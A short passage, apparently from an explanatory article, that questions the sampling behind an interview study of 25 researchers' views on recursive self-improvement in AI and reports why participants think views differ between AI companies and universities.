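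Field and colleagues did not choose their 25 participants at random. They invited 182 researchers and recruited 10 of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Some of the others had written about recursive self-improvement or attended related workshops. The 20 out of 25 result therefore can't show that concern has grown since 2016, when AI Impacts asked a much wider group a different question. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave for their views.

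Participants offered several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. One researcher with experience at a leading company said that insiders had watched systems improve quickly and seen earlier objections prove false. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The divide was not complete, since one researcher at a leading company expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would begin suddenly. Participants at the companies also said that strong believers often leave universities to join them, so the divide may partly reflect where people with different opinions choose to work.
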